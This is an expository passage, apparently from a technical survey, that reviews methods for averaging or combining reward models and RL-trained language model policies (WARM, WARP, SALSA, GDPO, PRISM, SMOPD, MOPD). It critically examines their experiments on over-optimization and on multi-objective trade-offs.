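WARM (weight averaged reward models) applies this recipe to reward models. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned ten small PaLM models to score summaries of Reddit posts, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). They kept these variations mild so the models would stay connected. A much larger PaLM model labelled the training comparisons and later judged the trained policies, much as a gold reward would.

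With clean labels, averaging the parameters of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores, as the first-order approximation predicts. To look for a difference, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels.

| Test comparisons | Weight averaging relative to score averaging |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | Matched the false label less often |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
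| New pairs from the same source | Similar or better |
| New pairs of summaries from other models | Better |

The reward models had memorized some of the false labels. They typically matched between a third and a half of them. Their accuracy on new pairs was roughly 77%, so without memorization they would have matched only about 23%. Weight averaging reduced this memorization. The gain on summaries from other models was small, less than one percentage point in the paper's main example.

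Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified reward model. Each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, and a learned feature must appear both in the network's internal representation and in its final scoring layer. If $s_j$ is the feature's contribution to the score, then with many runs

$$r_{\text{scores averaged}} \approx \sum_j p_j\, s_j, \qquad r_{\text{weights averaged}} \approx \sum_j p_j^2\, s_j$$

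Score averaging takes the mean of the product of the two layers, while weight averaging takes the product of their means. If a fraction $p_j$ of runs learn feature $j$, the feature gets weight $p_j$ under score averaging and $p_j^2$ under weight averaging. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore drops from 0.9 to 0.81, and one that 20% learn drops from 0.2 to 0.04. The difference, $p_j - p_j^2$, is exactly the second-order error from the expansion above. In this model the error is helpful because it shrinks the rarer feature proportionally more, and that feature is more likely to be memorized noise.

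A feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues accept that if every reward model relies on summary length, the averaged one probably will too. Their experiment flipped labels at random, which creates errors that differ between runs and that averaging can remove.

They then trained policies by reinforcement learning and tracked quality with a control reward model, which was larger than the individual reward models and pretrained separately. With a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse, whether the labels were clean or noisy. Averaging the scores of two reward models led to earlier over-optimization and a clearly lower control score than averaging their weights.

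With clean labels, the best policy was trained for 3,500 steps on the weight average of six reward models. Its summaries beat the starting policy's in 99.8% of the PaLM judge's comparisons, and beat those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%. Averaging all ten reward models delayed over-optimization further but didn't improve peak performance, possibly because the last four were less accurate. A separate best-of-$n$ test used training labels from the control model, as in the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. The weight average again did better than the score average.

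These results don't show that weight averaging beats a good reward ensemble. To save computation, the researchers averaged the scores of only two reward models, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three. The researchers also didn't test the worst-case reward or a lower confidence bound, citing Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a simple mean often does as well. A single averaged network can't use either rule, because its one score doesn't show when the original models disagree. Weight averaging also can't combine reward models from different pretraining runs, which formed the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

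### Averaging policies

Five months after WARM, many of the same researchers applied weight averaging to the policies. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, wanted a higher reward for a given KL divergence from the starting model. Unlike the rewarded soups of Rame and colleagues, which average policies trained on different rewards, their policies all trained on the same reward model and differed only in the order of the prompts. WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) has three steps:

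1. Train each policy with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own parameters, instead of towards the fixed starting model. After every training step, the anchor becomes $\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\, \theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\, \theta$, with $\mu = 0.01$.
2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two policies' parameter changes and $\Omega$ is the angle between them, the merged policy is $\theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\, \delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\, \delta_2$.
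3. Move back towards the start by taking $(1-\eta)\, \theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\, \theta_{\text{merged}}$, usually with $\eta = 0.3$.

The result can serve as the starting model for another round.

The moving anchor trails the policy by roughly 100 training steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go. In tests on Gemma 7B, a fixed anchor with $\beta = 0.1$ limited the reward to about −0.62, and one with $\beta = 0.01$ limited it to about −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. The moving anchor gave a higher reward than the fixed ones at the same KL divergence, except at low divergence, where it tied with $\beta = 0.01$.

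Ramé and colleagues used spherical interpolation because the two parameter changes were almost perpendicular. A plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 71% as long as either one, which shrinks the effect of training. Spherical interpolation restores the length by giving each change a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5. This increases the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, the same factor that Hamidieh and colleagues use to correct the product of two unrelated policies. Ramé and colleagues found that the spherical merge had a higher reward than either policy and a slightly higher KL divergence than the plain average.

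When the policies are weighted equally, the spherical merge is a stretched version of the plain average. If the angle is about the same in every layer, moving from either merge back towards the starting model passes through the same models. The spherical rule mainly allows the merged policy to go further from the starting model.

Step 3 resembles a stronger KL penalty. To first order, it takes a geometric mean of the merged policy and the starting policy. Liu and colleagues showed that such a mean is equivalent to retraining with a penalty $1/\eta$ times as strong, or 3.3 times for $\eta = 0.3$.

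In the experiments, merging two policies and moving the result back towards the initial policy gave a higher reward at each KL divergence than either training run had reached. Merging up to five policies further improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If every policy had reached the exact optimum for the shared reward, they would have been identical and merging them would have changed nothing. The gain must therefore come from incomplete training. A plausible explanation is that each run adds some random movement that increases KL divergence without increasing reward, and averaging cancels part of it.

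By the same reasoning, WARP can reduce over-optimization only to a limited extent. If the shared reward model overrates long answers, every policy learns to write long answers, and the averaged policy will write them too. Ramé and colleagues also couldn't measure over-optimization directly, because they trained against the largest reward model available to them and had no better model to use as a control. They acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only near the starting policy, so higher reward at a given KL divergence may partly come from exploiting the model's errors more effectively.

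They therefore also compared the policies' answers with those of three open models. The scores below run from −1.5 to 1.5, and positive scores favour the policy in the row.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B, version 1 | Against Mistral 7B, version 2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, version 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
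| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round of merging clearly helped. But by the third round, WARP had used 46,000 training steps across its policies, about five times as many as one 9,000-step run, so some of the later gain may come from extra training. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence kept improving through round 5, while the preference scores stopped rising after round 3. This could be an early sign of over-optimization, though the preference scores did not clearly fall.

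The third-round model also scored 66.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 7B version 1.1. The two models came from different training processes, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

The main WARP experiments include neither WARM nor a conservative reward ensemble. WARM and WARP work at different stages, so a developer can use both. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025), a later family of open-weight models, lists improved versions of both among its reinforcement learning methods but doesn't specify how much either contributed.

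Because a DPO policy contains an implied reward model, averaging several DPO policies is also a way of averaging reward models, as the WARM paper points out. Unlike WARP's policies, the DPO policies could carry independent errors in the reward.

### Averaging the reference policy

Weight averaging can also change the reference model used in the KL penalty. In SALSA (soup-based alignment learning for stronger adaptation), the penalty keeps the policy close to the average of two instruction-tuned models. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) trained these models on the same data with different random seeds and started reinforcement learning from one of them.

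Before any reinforcement learning, the averaged model scored higher on the reward model than either of the two models it combined. With three models, the score was highest when they were mixed in nearly equal proportions. The researchers then trained three models with PPO, using either the usual reference policy or the averaged one, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers. The table shows SALSA's win rate over ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win.

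| Starting model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |

All nine results favour SALSA, five by more than two standard errors when ties are excluded. But the baseline was weak, because ordinary PPO won only 50 to 54% of comparisons with its starting model. SALSA is therefore not necessarily better than well-tuned PPO.

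The two methods also used very different penalties, because Chegini and colleagues chose the best strength for each, 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.01 for SALSA. At 0.01, ordinary PPO produced gibberish, so the averaged reference allowed a penalty twenty times weaker without an obvious collapse. With a strong penalty, SALSA's answers shrank towards nothing. An empty answer has no KL divergence from any reference. SALSA starts some distance from its reference, so it can reduce the penalty by writing less, whereas ordinary PPO starts with a divergence of zero and gains nothing from shorter answers.

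One of their tests bears on whether weight averaging is equivalent to a product. Instead of averaging the two reference models, the researchers penalized the policy for its average KL divergence from both. For two references $a$ and $b$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z}\sqrt{ab}\big) - \log Z$$

where $Z$ rescales the geometric mean $\sqrt{ab}$ to sum to one. The double penalty is therefore a single penalty towards the product of the two references. With Mistral, it won only 47% and 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on two benchmarks, while SALSA won 52% and 54%. This suggests that the averaged network can be a better reference than the product it approximates. The evidence is thin, because neither loss is distinguishable from a tie and the researchers don't report tuning the penalty strength for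 the double penalty as they did for the other two methods.

SALSA used one reward model throughout, so, like WARP, it can't correct that model's errors. It might even expose more of them, since a weaker penalty lets the policy move further. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments give some reassurance, but SALSA didn't track a gold reward during training.

### How training affects merging

The members in these experiments had nearly identical training. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, tested members with different specialities. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B on example answers, without reinforcement learning, and found that the result of merging depended heavily on each copy's training data.

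In a merge of two Qwen copies, one trained only on mathematics and the other only on code, raising the code model's weight cut accuracy on MATH-500 problems from about 85% to below 50%. When each copy was instead trained on a 70-to-30 mixture of the two subjects, the merged model did well on both across a wide range of weights. The paper attributes the first result to the copies having drifted into separate regions of parameter space.

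That comparison exaggerates the problem because the code specialist scored only 54% on MATH-500, so accuracy would have fallen steeply along the path even with perfect linear connectivity. Mixed training also made both endpoints good at both subjects. When the researchers merged specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following and searched for the best weights, plain averaging still scored 83% on MATH-500, close to the mathematics specialist's 84%.

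Merging models with different answer styles failed more clearly. The researchers trained one copy to answer briefly and another to reason at length, and wanted the merged model to choose between the styles based on a signal in the prompt. Instead, it used the style of whichever copy had more weight for every prompt. At one setting, the Qwen model's answers became abnormally long. Mixed training preserved the distinction between short and long answers.

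In each round, the full method of Kim and colleagues trains each member on a mixture weighted towards one goal, tests many sets of merging weights, and uses the best merged model as the next starting point. The tests also determine the next round's training mixtures. Restarting from a shared model keeps the members from drifting too far apart, much as repeated rounds do in WARP. The method had the highest average score on both models across mathematics, code and instruction following. The mixtures and weights chosen for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also transferred to one with 0.5 billion parameters, where the method averaged 37.5%, compared with 34.1% for equal merging of specialists and 33.4% for training on an equal mixture.

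Members need different errors for averaging to cancel them, but training them more differently can make their parameters incompatible. Mixed training makes the members more alike, which reduces the incompatibility but may also make them share more errors. Kim and colleagues leave merging after reinforcement learning to future work, so their experiments can't show how this trade-off affects over-optimization.

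### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a product or minimum of policies with a reward ensemble under the same gold reward. In the closest experiments, Coste and colleagues had a gold reward but merged no policies, and Barla and colleagues tested a minimum of policies, but not against a reward ensemble. Hamidieh and colleagues compared a product of policies with training on the combined reward, but they had no gold reward, so they could not tell whether either policy had over-optimized.

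This comparison matters most for a developer whose reward models are unreliable. The experiment would need one set of reward models trained on the same gold labels. The experimenter would train one policy on the mean of the models' reward estimates and another on the worst case, then train a separate policy on each reward model and merge those policies in three ways, by product, by minimum and by weight averaging. Comparing the policies' gold reward at equal KL divergence would show which approach was safer.

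The algebra implies that the product of the policies should perform as well as a policy trained on the mean reward if training is exact, but real training could favour either. Training on the mean reward selects for responses that score well across all the reward models, including responses that they all overrate. Training the policies separately doesn't directly select for such responses, so their product might produce fewer of them. On the other hand, each policy is trained on only one reward model and may over-optimize badly before the merge. A policy that moves much further from the reference than the others will also dominate the product.

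## Head-to-head trials with conflicting objectives

When objectives conflict, researchers compare methods by their Pareto fronts rather than by a gold reward, because a policy that does better on one objective may do worse on another. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other available policy scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. On a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness, the front is the outer edge of the scores a method can reach.

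Merging specialists should at least beat switching between them. If one specialist averages 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another averages 2 and 8, picking one at random with equal probability for each prompt averages 5 and 5. Varying the probabilities lets this mixture of policies reach every point on the straight line between the two specialists' scores, so a merged policy is useful only if it scores beyond that line. A harder test is whether the merged policy matches the Pareto front obtained by training on weighted sums of the rewards. The product of policies would reach the same front if training were exact.

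Three details affect how much such a trial can show. A developer can tune the weights in a summed reward, so a trial that tunes only the method that combines policies favours that method. Training several policies usually takes more compute than training one. And if the reward models used in training also supply the final scores, a policy that exploits their errors will look like an improvement.

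### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for the text tasks. For most tasks, they chose two reward models, trained one specialist on each with PPO, and averaged the specialists' parameters at weights from 0 to 1. To combine the rewards instead, they trained separate policies on $(1-\mu)\,r_1 + \mu\, r_2$ for several values of $\mu$, though on some tasks only for $\mu = 0.5$. They then measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better.

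The two routes nearly tied. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for weight averaging and 0.340 for the summed reward. On Reddit posts it was 1.176 and 1.186, respectively, and on image captions it was 0.140 for both. The summed reward did slightly better at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk fast with little effort. Weight averaging did better with an image generator trained on two scores for visual appeal. In that test, averages that gave the second specialist 10 or 20% of the weight beat the first specialist on the score it was trained to maximize. The first specialist clearly hadn't reached its best possible score, so incomplete training may explain weight averaging's advantage there.

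Comparing whole fronts is fair because nobody has to guess the right reward weights. Weight averaging also used less compute, needing two runs instead of as many as eleven. But in the text experiments, the reward models used for training also produced the final scores. For captions, the researchers also checked metrics left out of training, and the averaged models still scored above the straight line between the specialists. This is only a mild check, because caption metrics resemble one another. Averaging the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters gave better captions but used twice the compute per caption.

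In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) merged single-objective models on request to serve users with conflicting tastes. They emphasized that the number of training runs grows linearly with the number of preferences, but exponentially when training on summed rewards. If users choose between two options on each of ten dimensions, such as brief or detailed answers, 20 specialist models cover every combination, while training a policy for each combination would take 1,024 runs.

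### When specialists are too far apart

Weight averaging can miss the best compromise even when every specialist is perfect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, give an example in which a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and there are two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists end up at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and their average is $(2, 0)$. The best point for the equally weighted sum is $(2, -0.6)$, which scores −2.6, compared with −3.5 for the average. The second reward penalizes errors in $y$ four times as heavily as the first does, so the best point is closer to the second specialist's $y$. Averaging the parameters does not account for this difference in penalties.

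Multiplying the policies would avoid this mistake. If $x$ and $y$ described a response instead of a model, and the reference policy were flat, each optimal policy would be a bell curve, narrower in the directions where its reward falls faster. The equally weighted product of the two curves peaks at exactly $(2, -0.6)$.

Xie and colleagues' method, Bone Soup, instead trains each specialist on a mixture of the rewards. With mixtures of 60/40 and 40/60, the specialists' average in the example is $(2, -0.58)$. Xie and colleagues prove that, for two rewards that fall off evenly in every direction but at different rates, specialists trained on mixtures beat single-reward specialists over at least 71% of the possible trade-offs, in a range centred on equal weights.

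Mixed rewards also helped in the experiments. A policy trained only on factuality moved away from its starting model so fast that the researchers had to stop training early. Policies trained with factuality as 60% or 80% of the reward were steadier and ended up more factual. This supports mixing rewards before training, even for a developer who plans to merge policies afterwards.

In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) argue that specialists with conflicting rewards can drift so far apart that their average does poorly on every reward. Their method, IterativeRS, averages the specialists every $m$ steps and restarts each one from the average. If $m$ is the length of the whole run, this is an ordinary rewarded soup. If $m = 1$ and training uses plain gradient descent, it is the same as training on the summed reward.

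They prove a limit on the shortfall from the best policy for the weighted objectives. If every specialist trains at every step, as in their experiments, the limit is

$$\frac{4L}{\mu^2(\gamma + T)}\Big[3L\Delta + 4(m-1)^2 G^2\Big] + \frac{\gamma L}{2(\gamma+T)}\,\|\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \theta^*\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $L$ and $\mu$ are the highest and lowest curvature of the losses, $G$ limits the size of the gradients, and $\Delta$ measures how much the objectives conflict. The distance from the starting parameters to the best ones is $\|\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \theta^*\|$, and $\gamma = \max(8L/\mu,\, m) - 1$. Ghari and colleagues suggest that a moderate $m$ may give the best balance, because a large $m$ raises $\gamma$, which shrinks the $\Delta$ term. But under the theorem's assumptions, the growth of $(m-1)^2$ always outweighs this, and the limit is lowest at $m = 1$.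 This supports using the summed reward, but the theorem assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

The case for repeated merging depends on the experiments. The table shows average scores over three equally weighted objectives. The summary scores also include ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | Summed reward | One merge, at the end | Repeated merges |
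|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

A single merge tied with the summed reward or beat it on every task, so the specialists didn't merge badly. The further gain from repeated merging fits the argument about drift, but the researchers didn't measure how far apart the specialists were. When they repeated the DNA task with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the three scores were nearly equal, at 0.579, 0.581 and 0.583. For molecules and DNA, the averages cover only outputs that no other output from the same model beat on every objective.

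The scoring in this trial is better than in most because the policies trained against small reward models and separate predictors scored the results, much like a gold reward. The other conditions favoured merging. Both merging methods update three specialists at each step, while the summed reward method updates one policy. On the summaries, the researchers also chose the best of seven sets of merging weights but kept the reward weights fixed at one third each.

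### Normalizing rewards before adding them

Later trials include a stronger reward-side method. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the average for the group of responses to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Adding several rewards before this step can lose information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, calls this reward collapse.

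Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward within the group first and add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is response $i$'s score on reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation over the group. A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards. In the example, with weights of 1 and before the final rescaling, the response that passes one test gets an advantage of 1, and the one that passes both gets 2. On a tool-calling task, both the correctness and format rewards improved more than when the researchers added the raw rewards.

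GDPO still takes a weighted sum of the rewards, but the effective weight of reward $k$ is $w_k/\sigma_k$, which changes from prompt to prompt. Like GRPO's normalization, it removes real differences in intensity along with arbitrary differences in scale. A reward that is the same for every response in the group contributes nothing.

### Combining logits during training

In July 2026, Liang and colleagues tested a policy-side method, PRISM, against summed rewards, multiplied rewards and GDPO. PRISM trains one positive policy for each reward and one shared negative policy, which learns to produce responses that do badly on any of the rewards. At every token, it combines their logits:

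$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k\, z_k^{+} - \gamma\, z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The combined model generates responses both during training and in use, and each positive policy learns from them using its own reward. For the negative policy, PRISM converts each reward's advantage to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean, so one very low score is enough to mark a response as a failure. For example, advantages of 1 and −3 become 0.73 and 0.05, which have a geometric mean of 0.19 and an ordinary average of 0.39.

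The method's derivation weakens the case against mixing rewards. If $\psi$ is the reward for the negative policy, the product identity implies that, with exact training, one policy trained on $\sum_k \alpha_k r_k - \gamma\psi$ would behave identically to the combined policies. None of the baselines included the failure penalty $\psi$, so the trial compares different rewards as well as different ways of combining objectives. The positive policies also share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, so conflicting rewards still update the same parameters.

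In the first test, the researchers trained small models on science questions, with one reward for a correct answer and another for following a required format. The table shows percentages for the weakest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. ScienceQA and GPQA are both sets of multiple-choice questions, but GPQA is much harder.

| Method | ScienceQA, format | ScienceQA, accuracy | GPQA, format | GPQA, accuracy | Overall |
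|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 74.1 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 41.4 |
| Multiplied rewards | 74.4 | 68.5 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 44.4 |
| GDPO | 80.4 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 45.0 |
| PRISM | 95.3 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 33.0 | 62.7 |

Most of PRISM's 17.8-point overall lead over GDPO comes from format. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. Format contributes 11.6 points of the lead, the joint measure 5.0 and accuracy 1.1. PRISM's accuracy was 1.4 points above the best baseline on ScienceQA and 2.2 points above it on GPQA. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about two points, roughly the size of PRISM's gain there.

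PRISM's lead was smaller on the other models. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the paper gives 71.3 for PRISM and 63.3 for GDPO, but PRISM's total doesn't match its components, which average about 65.9 when calculated in the same way as the other rows. With 3 billion parameters, PRISM scored 69.3 and the plain sum 68.7. Every method lowered that model's GPQA accuracy, from 33.9% before training to 31.9% with PRISM and 29.9% or lower with the others.

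The researchers also trained the 3-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The strict measure requires a fully correct call in the required format, and the lenient measure ignores format errors. The lower rows show results for versions of PRISM with parts removed.

| Method | Format | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 64.4 | 27.8 | 51.3 |
| Multiplied rewards | 88.2 | 33.7 | 51.0 |
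| GDPO | 93.8 | 36.4 | 52.1 |
| PRISM | 95.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| PRISM with one positive policy for all rewards | 94.0 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| PRISM without the negative policy | 94.9 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| PRISM with each policy generating its own training responses | 94.8 | 34.6 | 52.5 |

PRISM and GDPO tied on strict accuracy. The version with one positive policy tests the central idea most directly, because it keeps the rest of the method but does not separate the rewards. Separating them added 0.9 points to lenient accuracy and 1.8 points to strict accuracy. These gains are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

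Liang and colleagues then varied the number of rewards from one to three, adding format and then length to correctness. After 6,000 training steps, adding rewards had hardly changed PRISM's correctness but had lowered that of GDPO and the multiplied reward. The summed reward kept its correctness but did worse on format and length. The researchers report that PRISM needed about 3,000 steps to converge with three rewards, while the other methods needed more than 6,000, so the comparison may show that PRISM learns faster rather than that it reaches a better trade-off. Each PRISM step with three rewards also runs four policies instead of one.

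PRISM's gains were small on helpfulness and harmlessness, the test with the clearest conflict. The average of the two scores was 3.41 for PRISM and 3.26 for the best baseline on one set of prompts, 3.65 and 3.53 on another, and 5.61 and 5.57 on a third. These scores came from the same reward models used in training. The KL penalty was only 0.001, and the researchers don't report how far each policy moved from its starting point, so PRISM may have scored higher simply by moving further.

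They also don't report tuning the baselines' reward weights. However, PRISM lets a developer change the trade-off after training. In one example, a user asked to buy two cinema tickets. The model called the purchase tool when most of the weight was on correctness, but looked up showtimes instead when most of it was on format or length. This flexibility adds little time, as a response took 2.12 seconds with three rewards, compared with 2.01 for a single policy.

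### Specialist teachers and a balanced student

In August 2026, Wang, Bao and colleagues combined the two routes in *SMOPD*. They wanted to fix GDPO's weakness on rewards that responses rarely earn. If each response has probability $p$ of passing a test, a group of $G$ responses contains both passes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, this is only 7.7%, and the policy learns nothing about that test from the other groups.

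SMOPD (Specialize-and-Merge Online Policy Distillation) has two stages:

1. Train two teachers with GDPO on the same two rewards but with opposite weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1 for one teacher and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other.
2. Train a student on its own responses. At each token, the student learns to match the average of the teachers' probabilities, and it also trains on the two rewards with equal weights.

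Both teachers guide every response, whereas routed distillation assigns each prompt to one teacher. The target is a token-level mixture, as if the student picked a teacher at random for every token. To save computation, the researchers keep only the 16 most likely tokens, which cover about 99.4% of the teachers' probability.

The first experiments used a tool-calling task with a detailed accuracy reward, from −3 to 3, and a format reward of 0 or 1. The in-domain score below is the sum of the two rewards, averaged over 80 test prompts. API-Bank is a separate test of 597 tool calls. A language model reviewed any API-Bank answer that didn't exactly match the reference.

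| Training | Format, 1.5B | In-domain, 1.5B | API-Bank, 1.5B | Format, 3B | In-domain, 3B | API-Bank, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 5.0% | 1.787 | 79.4% | 97.5% | 2.758 | 72.2% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 8.8% | 1.849 | 83.6% | 97.5% | 2.728 | 76.4% |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.2% | 1.791 | 80.9% | 95.0% | 2.745 | 76.9% |
| Format teacher | 97.5% | 2.746 | 80.2% | 97.2% | 2.712 | 77.9% |
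| SMOPD | 97.5% | 2.740 | 87.1% | 97.5% | 2.738 | 77.4% |

The main claim is that SMOPD raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's format compliance from 8.8% to 97.5% and its in-domain score by 48%. But the format teacher, a single GDPO run with different reward weights, matched both results. A developer who had tried a few weightings would have found the same improvement without distillation, using about a third of the training. The large gain therefore shows that equal weights were a poor choice for the baseline.

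At 3 billion parameters there was no format problem to fix, and the plain sum scored slightly higher than SMOPD. Using less specialized teachers, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, raised SMOPD's score to 2.757. The researchers call this the best of their 3-billion-parameter runs on the task, but the plain sum scored 2.758.

SMOPD's best result was on API-Bank at 1.5 billion parameters, where it beat the format teacher by 6.9 points. If only exact matches count, the lead was 2.0 points, about one standard error. At 3 billion parameters, the format teacher did better by both measures. On another tool-calling benchmark, the smaller SMOPD model scored 70.7%, below GDPO's 72.6%.

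The results were more favourable when the rewards conflicted. These experiments used three models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, with teacher weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The table gives the average of the two scores over three sets of prompts. GD²PO is a version of GDPO that discards any response that scores above the group's average on one reward and below it on the other.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
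|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 5.607 | 5.425 | 5.461 |
| GDPO | 5.598 | 5.498 | 5.583 |
| GD²PO | 5.650 | 5.571 | 5.605 |
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.511 | 5.500 | 5.308 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 5.620 | 5.522 | 5.242 |
| SMOPD | 5.669 | 5.646 | 5.590 |

The student beat both its teachers on all three models and beat GD²PO on two. Changing the reward weights explained the format result, but it doesn't explain this one, because neither teacher did as well as the student. However, the trial included only two unequal weightings for each model, and each teacher was trained to favour one goal.

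An experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model tested the two parts of the student's training separately and together. GDPO alone scored 5.498, distillation alone 5.544, and both together 5.639. The student learns nothing more from distillation once it matches the teachers' mixture, but the balanced reward can keep improving it. The gain from using both is the best evidence in these trials for combining the routes instead of choosing one.

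SMOPD's distillation loss is the KL divergence from the teachers' mixture to the student, which penalizes the student for assigning low probability to any token that either teacher assigns high probability. Reversing the direction of the divergence, as in the usual form of on-policy distillation, lowered the score from 5.646 to 5.563. Giving more weight to whichever teacher seemed more relevant to a response or token made no consistent difference.

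Compute could still explain part of the advantage. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO trained for 66 steps, while the teachers and student together trained for 198. Wang and colleagues didn't test a GDPO run of that length. They also scored every policy with the two reward models used in training, so a student that had learned to exploit errors in those models would have scored higher, even on new prompts.

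## Comparisons and reports from large training runs

Developers of large models usually want one model with many skills, such as solving maths problems, fixing software, following instructions and using tools. Each skill has its own training prompts and scoring method. In 2026, several developers trained a specialist for each skill and merged the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. This method did better than mixed RL in early results, but later comparisons have found little difference in average quality.

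### Training the specialists and the student

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure that the Chinese company Xiaomi developed. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a base model on example answers that cover every skill. This gives a shared checkpoint.
2. Make one copy of the checkpoint for each skill and train it by reinforcement learning on that skill alone. Each specialist can have its own reward, data and training settings.
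3. Start a student from the same checkpoint and train it to match the specialists, which no longer change.

In the third stage, the student writes its own response to each prompt. The prompt's subject determines which specialist acts as the teacher, $T(x)$. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token, following the text that the student had written so far. The token's score is

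$$A_t = \log \pi_{T(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.03, the score is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. The researchers limit the scores to between −5 and 5 to keep training stable.

The teacher scores text that the student generated, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. The teacher also scores every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a response thousands of tokens long. Scoring text is much faster than generating it. Xiaomi ran the teachers as separate services alongside the student, and they added almost no time to training.

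Starting the teacher and student from the same checkpoint matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that was better at mathematics. On problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student scored 46% and 52% with the larger teacher, compared with 51% and 65% with the specialist. The 52% was lower than the student's 2026 score before distillation. In a variant that compared the two models on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and both scores fell below 1%. The larger model's probabilities were much further from the student's at the start, with a KL divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

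### One teacher per prompt

With this routing, only one specialist scores each response, so there are no conflicting scores to reconcile. The mathematics specialist may have become worse at writing code, but it never scores code.

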